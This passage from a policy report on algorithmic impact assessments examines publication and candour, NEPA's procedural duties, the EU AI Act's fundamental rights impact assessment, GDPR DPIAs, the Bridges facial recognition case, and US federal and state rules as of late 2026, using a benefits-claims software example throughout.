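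People may write less candidly if they expect journalists and opposing lawyers to read the assessment. Redaction does little to prevent this, because a worried author will leave the damaging sentence out of the original. Such omissions are serious because, as Selbst argues, a note of a known risk may be the most valuable part of the record.

The evidence that publication makes assessors less frank is indirect. *Null Compliance* cites older work on officials who block research that could expose them, and on firms that report a problem only when hiding it would hurt them more. New York's employers face that kind of choice. But this work is about whether organisations investigate and disclose problems, and it does not compare how frankly assessors write for public and private readers. Assessors may also hold back in a confidential report because they fear a manager's reaction, or a court order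 to release it years later.

A sensible compromise is to keep two documents. The working file would contain early doubts, disagreements and rejected designs, and a regulator could read it at any time. The public report would contain the findings, the evidence for them and every residual risk the agency had accepted. Lawmakers could also protect organisations from some of the legal risk of publishing. The researchers found no federal guidance offering such protection to New York's employers. The protection should cover only the act of disclosure, because a company that knowingly harms people should not escape liability by mentioning the harm in a report.

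Whoever writes the public version of an assessment can leave out the worst findings, so someone independent should compare it with the full file. Each redaction should carry a reason and a date for reconsidering it. If a public agency's system affects people's income or rights, the agency should by default publish the full assessment, with a few such redactions. For private products, a summary backed by a regulator is a reasonable substitute, but only if the regulator has the staff and legal power to read the full text and test its claims.

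### What a published report needs

The outside firm's bounded conclusion about the claims software already gives the version, the use, the test results, the residual risk and who paid. For outsiders to check a published report, it should also include:

- **Definitions:** what counts as an error, so that an outsider can count errors in the same way.
- **The evidence:** the test report and expert reviews, or the name of someone who has them and will answer requests.
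- **The gaps:** what the assessor did not test, did not know or has withheld, as three separate lists.
- **The history:** earlier versions, with dates and reasons for important changes.
- **A way to object:** an address for challenges and a deadline for answering them.

American environmental law has long required agencies to respond to public comments on their impact statements. Mehta and colleagues mention a 2020 statement that drew about 59,000 comments, so answering them individually may be impractical. The benefits agency could group similar objections and publish one reply to each group. If the advice office reported five valid claims in the fraud queue, the agency would have to explain them in public or correct its error rate.

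## What does a completed assessment settle in law?

The benefits agency might admit that its published error rate was too low and keep using the software. Whether a court could stop it depends on whether the agency's duty is procedural or substantive. A procedural duty requires the agency to study the likely effects before it acts, so a thorough assessment meets that duty even if the findings are alarming. A substantive duty requires it to achieve a result, such as keeping wrongful fraud flags below a limit.

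### A ski resort and a railway

A dispute over a ski resort established that the American law that started impact assessment is procedural. In 1978 a company asked the US Forest Service for permission to build on Sandy Butte, a mountain in Washington State. The Forest Service wrote an impact statement of almost 150 pages, with 12 appendices, comparing five levels of development, the largest with 16 lifts for 10,500 skiers. The agency predicted that smoke from stoves and fireplaces in the valley would harm air quality, that a pair of spotted owls would probably disappear, and that 31 of 75 other species would decline.

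The statement also suggested remedies, such as limiting the number of wood stoves, but described them as conceptual. Most of the remedies outside the resort depended on state and local governments. A citizens' group sued, and an appeals court ruled that the Forest Service had to mitigate the harm and explain in detail how it would do so.

In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed a lower court and held that the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) exists to prevent "uninformed—rather than unwise" decisions. The Forest Service had to discuss mitigation in enough detail to show that it had evaluated the consequences fairly, but it did not have to adopt a mitigation plan. The Court added that the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the proposed ski resort even if the entire local herd of mule deer would be lost.

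If a similar law covered the claims software, the benefits agency would have to report that its slow queue can lead to eviction warnings from the housing office, and discuss what either office could do about this. The agency could then launch the software without changing anything.

The resort's backers abandoned it in 1995 for financial and logistical reasons, according to HistoryLink, an online encyclopedia of Washington State history. As a result, nobody learned whether the predictions about owls and wood smoke were right.

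A procedural duty can continue after the first approval. In a companion case about the Elk Creek Dam in Oregon, the US Supreme Court held that an agency must supplement its environmental impact statement if it still has major work to do and new information shows significant effects it has not considered. But the Court accepted the Army Corps of Engineers' judgement that the new information about this dam did not require a supplement.

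The Court gave agencies even more discretion in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a 2025 case about a planned railway in Utah. Buffa, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *US Supreme Court Clarifies Scope of Review Under NEPA*, report that the justices ruled 8–0 for the federal board that had approved the line. The board did not have to study the effects of the oil drilling and refining at either end. The Court called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" (quoted by the law firm WilmerHale) and told judges to defer to agencies' reasonable choices about what to study and how deeply.

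Another law firm's summary, Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, notes that a court may leave an approval in force while the agency repairs a defective statement, and that agencies need not analyse effects they have no authority to prevent. If lawmakers copied the second rule into an AIA law, harms that arise between systems would be easier to miss, because the benefits agency could say that eviction warnings were the housing office's responsibility.

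The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, writes that the Supreme Court has never ruled for a NEPA challenger, but complains that some lower courts turned the law into a powerful tool for defeating infrastructure projects. If so, procedural duties can have large practical effects, because a developer may lose its funding while an agency rewrites an environmental impact statement. But the delay does not depend on how harmful the project is, so it can stop good projects too.

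### Laws that make approval depend on the result

Other American laws do forbid certain outcomes. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee because it would have wiped out the snail darter, a small fish protected by the Endangered Species Act. A better study of the fish would not have allowed the dam to go ahead. Congress exempted the project the following year, which made elected politicians responsible for choosing the dam over the fish.

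Drug approval also depends on test results. American regulators must refuse a new drug if the manufacturer's tests do not show that it is safe for its proposed use, or if there is too little evidence that it works. A company that runs every required trial but gets bad results has no right to sell the drug.

Most AIA laws are closer to NEPA, which requires an assessment but doesn't make approval depend on the findings. Canada's directive goes a little further by requiring more senior approval at higher impact levels, but no score prohibits a system. To make approval depend on safety, lawmakers would have to add a rule such as "no agency may use software that sends more than 1 in 1,000 valid claims to the fraud queue". They would then have to defend that limit and the method for measuring it in public.

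### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

The EU's AI Act requires some deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk system. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, the duty applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services, for most of the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act. Critical infrastructure is exempt. Banks and insurers must also do a FRIA if they use AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

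If the benefits agency were in an EU country, it would probably need a FRIA, because the annex includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits. The supplier might argue that sorting claims into queues only prepares for the eligibility decision. The Act does exempt some preparatory tasks, but not when the system profiles people, and software that predicts fraud is likely to do that.

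The assessment must describe:

- the processes in which the deployer will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use the system;
- the groups of people likely to be affected;
- the specific risks of harm to those groups, taking into account what the provider has disclosed;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaints procedure.

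None of these items requires a test result, an estimate of how likely a harm is, or a conclusion that the residual risk is acceptable. The last item mostly concerns what happens after something goes wrong. The benefits agency could cover the required headings by writing that some claimants may lose their homes because of late payments and describing its complaints desk. Other laws might still forbid what it planned to do.

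Deployers can also choose whom to consult. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 96*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, suggests that they "could" involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations, where appropriate.

The deployer sends the completed template to its national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. The deployer does not have to wait for permission to start using the system. Under the Act's 2024 text, public authorities must also enter a summary of the findings in an EU database, most of which is public.

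The deployer must update the assessment if it considers that any of the required information has changed, so it decides whether its own extra work is necessary. In similar cases, a deployer can rely on an earlier fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) or on an assessment by the provider. This saves time but could mean that assumptions made for one town are applied to another.

Completing a FRIA does not create a legal presumption that the system is safe or that its use is lawful. The penalty for failing to complete one is less clear and depends largely on national law, because the 2024 text sets maximum fines for breaches of many duties but does not list Article 27 among them.

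Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* reports that a package of amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Deployers' FRIA duty now applies from 2 December 2027.

The amendments also make it easier to reuse a DPIA. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a deployer can refer to the relevant sections of its DPIA or copy them into the FRIA. This avoids writing the same description twice, but a mistake in the DPIA may reach the FRIA without anyone rechecking it.

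On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft of the questionnaire that deployers will have to use. The draft follows the six items in Article 27, and the public can comment until 15 January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The Commission also invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. These trials could show whether deployers with similar systems report similar risks, if the organisers compare the answers as well as asking whether the questions were clear.

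### The provider's conformity assessment

A FRIA is different from the conformity assessment, which the provider of a high-risk system must complete before selling the system or putting it into service. The provider has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. These require the provider's safety measures to leave only risk that the provider judges acceptable, a substantive test that a FRIA lacks.

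For most uses in the AI Act's annex, including benefits, providers check their own systems. AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through the product's usual procedure, with the Act's requirements added. If that procedure lets a manufacturer avoid an outside check by following official standards, the amended EU rules allow this only when the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

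The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026, explains that a system conforming to the EU's harmonised standards is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

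A system can comply with every requirement and still be too dangerous to use as it is. Under the Act, authorities must demand corrective action if a compliant high-risk system still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A supplier's declaration of conformity would therefore not prevent a regulator from acting on evidence that the claims software was harming people.

The supplier's conformity assessment and the agency's FRIA also cover different causes of harm. The supplier might build accurate software and correctly declare that it conforms, while the agency understaffs the slow queue. Or the agency might write an excellent FRIA for software that the supplier never tested on claims from people with two employers.

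### When a data protection assessment can delay a launch

The agency's use of personal data would probably be risky enough to require a DPIA too. For a DPIA, Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the agency to describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks, and set out measures to address them. A FRIA has no express test of necessity or proportionality, so the DPIA is more demanding in this respect.

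If the DPIA shows that the risk would remain high despite the planned measures, Article 36 requires the organisation to consult its data protection authority before processing begins. If the authority thinks the processing would break the law, it has eight weeks to give written advice, or fourteen in complex cases. It can also order changes or ban the processing.

This is the closest EU assessment law comes to making a deployer's launch depend on its assessment's findings. But the organisation rates its own residual risk, so if the benefits agency decides that its planned safeguards reduce the risk from "high" to "medium", it can start without consulting anyone. The authority may disagree later, but it may not see the DPIA until somebody complains.

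A completed data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is evidence that the organisation thought about the risks, but it does not create a presumption that the processing is lawful. An organisation that fails to do a required DPIA, or to consult when it should, risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Countries can set different rules for fining public bodies. The GDPR does not require organisations to publish DPIAs, though European regulators recommend publishing at least a summary.

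### How a court tested the assessment of police facial recognition

The Court of Appeal closely examined a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, decided in August 2020. South Wales Police had used cameras that could scan up to 50 faces a second and compare them with a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people. The system automatically deleted the facial data of people who did not match. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, brought the case after the force twice used the cameras near him in Cardiff, once in a shopping street and once at a protest outside a defence exhibition.

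The police had completed a DPIA, and a lower court had found it adequate. The Court of Appeal disagreed because the DPIA rested on the mistaken assumption that the use of the cameras was compatible with the right to private life. The force's policies gave individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, so the court held that the use of the cameras lacked a sufficient legal basis. As a result, the DPIA had neither properly assessed the risks to people's rights nor included measures to deal with them.

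The court did more than check that the police had filled in each section. But it found the DPIA deficient because it had already found the policies deficient, so the judgment is weaker evidence that judges will recalculate an assessor's risk ratings. The lower court had said that judges should not necessarily substitute their own view on every point, but should intervene when an assessor works from a false basis or clearly falls short.

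The Court of Appeal went further on equality law, finding that the police had never sought to satisfy themselves that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias, although they had also written an equality impact assessment. The supplier would not disclose its training data for commercial reasons. The judges said this might be understandable, but the police still had to meet their own duty by checking for bias directly or getting independent verification.

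The judges also said there was no clear evidence that the software was biased, but the police still broke the law by failing to find out whether it was. A benefits agency with a similar duty could not defend itself by citing a lack of proof that its software was unfair to disabled claimants if nobody had checked.

Bridges lost his argument that the police had used the cameras disproportionately, because the court thought the effect on him was negligible and the potential benefits were great. The judgment therefore did not ban the technology. The force later rewrote its policies, had the National Physical Laboratory test the software, and resumed using live facial recognition. The case was still valuable because it forced the police to look for bias.

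### The United States in December 2026

No general federal law requires American companies to do an AIA. A White House memorandum requires federal agencies to do one, and states have taken different approaches. Colorado's 2024 law never took effect, but the table includes it because it offered companies legal protection in return for an assessment.

| Rule | Who assesses | Who receives the report | What follows from failure | Does completion protect the assessor? |
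|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal memorandum M-25-21 | The agency using high-impact AI | Agency officials, and the White House budget office if it asks | The agency must stop using the system until it complies, unless it has a waiver | No |
| Colorado's 2024 law (repealed) | The deployer, every year | The attorney general, on request | The attorney general could have sued | Yes, as part of compliance that created a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care |
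| Colorado's 2026 law | Nobody has to | There is no assessment report; affected people get notices and explanations | For breaches of its other duties, penalties of up to $20,000 per violation | No |
| California's privacy rules | The business using the data | The state privacy agency gets a summary, and the full report on request | The privacy agency or attorney general can seek penalties | No |

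In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave federal agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The impact assessment must cover the system's purpose and expected benefits, the quality of its data, its possible impacts, its costs and the plans for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. The memorandum also requires testing before deployment.

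The signature makes a named person responsible for deciding that the agency can tolerate the remaining risk. This is much clearer than a FRIA, which can be complete without anyone accepting that risk. But each agency judges its own work, and its chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase risk overall or unacceptably obstruct critical operations. A future White House could withdraw the memorandum without asking Congress, and an affected person would have difficulty enforcing it in court because it is an internal instruction.

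Colorado's 2024 law required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. It also required annual impact assessments, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* describes. Legislators postponed its start from February 2026 to 30 June. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the law met a federal legal challenge and heavy criticism from industry. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the original law, told CBS News (2026) that it had been "pretty aggressive".

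The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It does not require developers or deployers to assess impacts. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), developers must tell deployers about a system's intended uses, training data and known limitations. Deployers must tell people when a system will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the system's role. That person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review, which the deployer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable".

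Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give a company 60 days to fix a fixable breach, but can skip this step if the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Complying with the new law is not a defence to breaking any other law. In a discrimination case, the court divides the fault between developer and deployer, and a developer generally cannot use a contract to pass its share of the liability to its customer.

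Colorado has replaced a duty to look for harm in advance with a duty to explain decisions afterwards. A rejected applicant may find an explanation more useful than a report they never see. But an explanation of one decision will not show whether the system rejects disabled applicants twice as often as others, which a good assessment might.

The new law also has exceptions that could matter to claims software. It covers decisions about public benefits but excludes activities related to fraud-prevention technology and "administrative routing" that does not materially influence access to those benefits. A deployer could argue that its slow queue is only routing and that its fraud queue is fraud prevention. Claimants could reply that a month's delay affects access to a benefit. The attorney general can write rules clarifying what counts as material influence.

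California's risk assessment rules took effect on 1 January 2026. They apply to businesses covered by the state's privacy law, so a public benefits agency would not have to comply. A business must weigh the risks to people's privacy against the benefits before it begins certain activities, such as selling personal information or using automated technology for significant decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education or health care. For activities that began before 2026, it has until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment.

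Businesses must submit their first summaries by 1 April 2028, and an executive must attest under penalty of perjury that the business did the assessments. A false attestation is therefore risky, but an executive can truthfully attest that an assessment was done even if it was done poorly. The privacy agency and the attorney general can require a business to provide the full report within 30 days. Businesses must also review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change.

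An early draft of the rules would have prohibited a business from going ahead with processing if the risks to privacy outweighed the benefits. The final version makes restricting or prohibiting such processing the "goal" of the assessment. This change replaced a substantive duty with one much closer to a procedural duty.

Members of Congress have proposed three major plans to regulate the most capable AI models, but none had become law by early December 2026. One of the plans, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

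### Should a good assessment earn legal protection?

Colorado's 2024 law shows how a legal reward could work. If the attorney general had sued a deployer that had complied with its duties, including the impact assessment, the court would have presumed that the deployer had taken reasonable care. The attorney general could have rebutted the presumption with evidence, for example that the deployer had ignored complaints or copied an old assessment.

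Such protection gives a company a reason to look for problems. Without it, an assessment can weaken the company's legal position, because a record that managers knew about a fault may help people who sue. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2026, first published in 2019) makes a broader case for encouraging companies to examine themselves. Katyal argues that legislators have been reluctant to act and that companies know far more about their systems than the public does. She recommends impact statements alongside codes of conduct and protection for whistleblowers, who could expose a company whose statement was false.

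A deployer that has completed a FRIA can still lose a discrimination case, so Article 27 provides no formal legal certainty. But an assessment may help a company in practice, by revealing a legal problem before a regulator finds it. Sirpa Rautio, director of the EU's rights agency, FRA, went further and said that assessing risks to fundamental rights "creates legal certainty for businesses".

Critics of giving companies legal protection for completing an assessment worry that they will do the cheapest one that qualifies. Suppose a software supplier faces a 5% chance of a £1 million judgment, an expected cost of £50,000. A perfunctory assessment costs £5,000, and one with proper testing costs £30,000. If either provides a complete defence, the supplier will buy the cheaper one. If only the one with proper testing does, the supplier has a reason to pay £30,000. If neither provides a defence,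 the testing pays for itself only if it reduces the expected cost of judgments by at least 60%, before counting the cost of any repairs.

The reward therefore works only if someone can tell the two kinds of assessment apart. *Bridges* suggests that courts can do so when an assessor has skipped an obvious question or started from a false premise. They may find it harder to spot a test that used the wrong claims, especially if they defer to the agency's technical choices, as in *Seven County*. Without the test data and the working file, a challenger will also find a presumption almost impossible to rebut.

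A complete defence would also leave the claimant to bear the whole loss, a problem that better testing cannot fix. If a supplier tests its software carefully and the software still wrongly delays someone's rent money, the claimant has lost just as much as if the supplier had been careless.

Lawmakers could avoid this by letting a good assessment reduce penalties without limiting compensation. Colorado's 2026 law does something similar on a small scale, although it no longer requires assessments. When the attorney general discovers a violation during a case, the court may count a repair within 60 days as a reason to lower the penalty. An assessment law could offer a larger reduction to a company that found the fault itself, reported it and fixed it before anyone complained. The company would then have a reason to look for faults, and a claimant who lost a flat before the repair could still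 sue.
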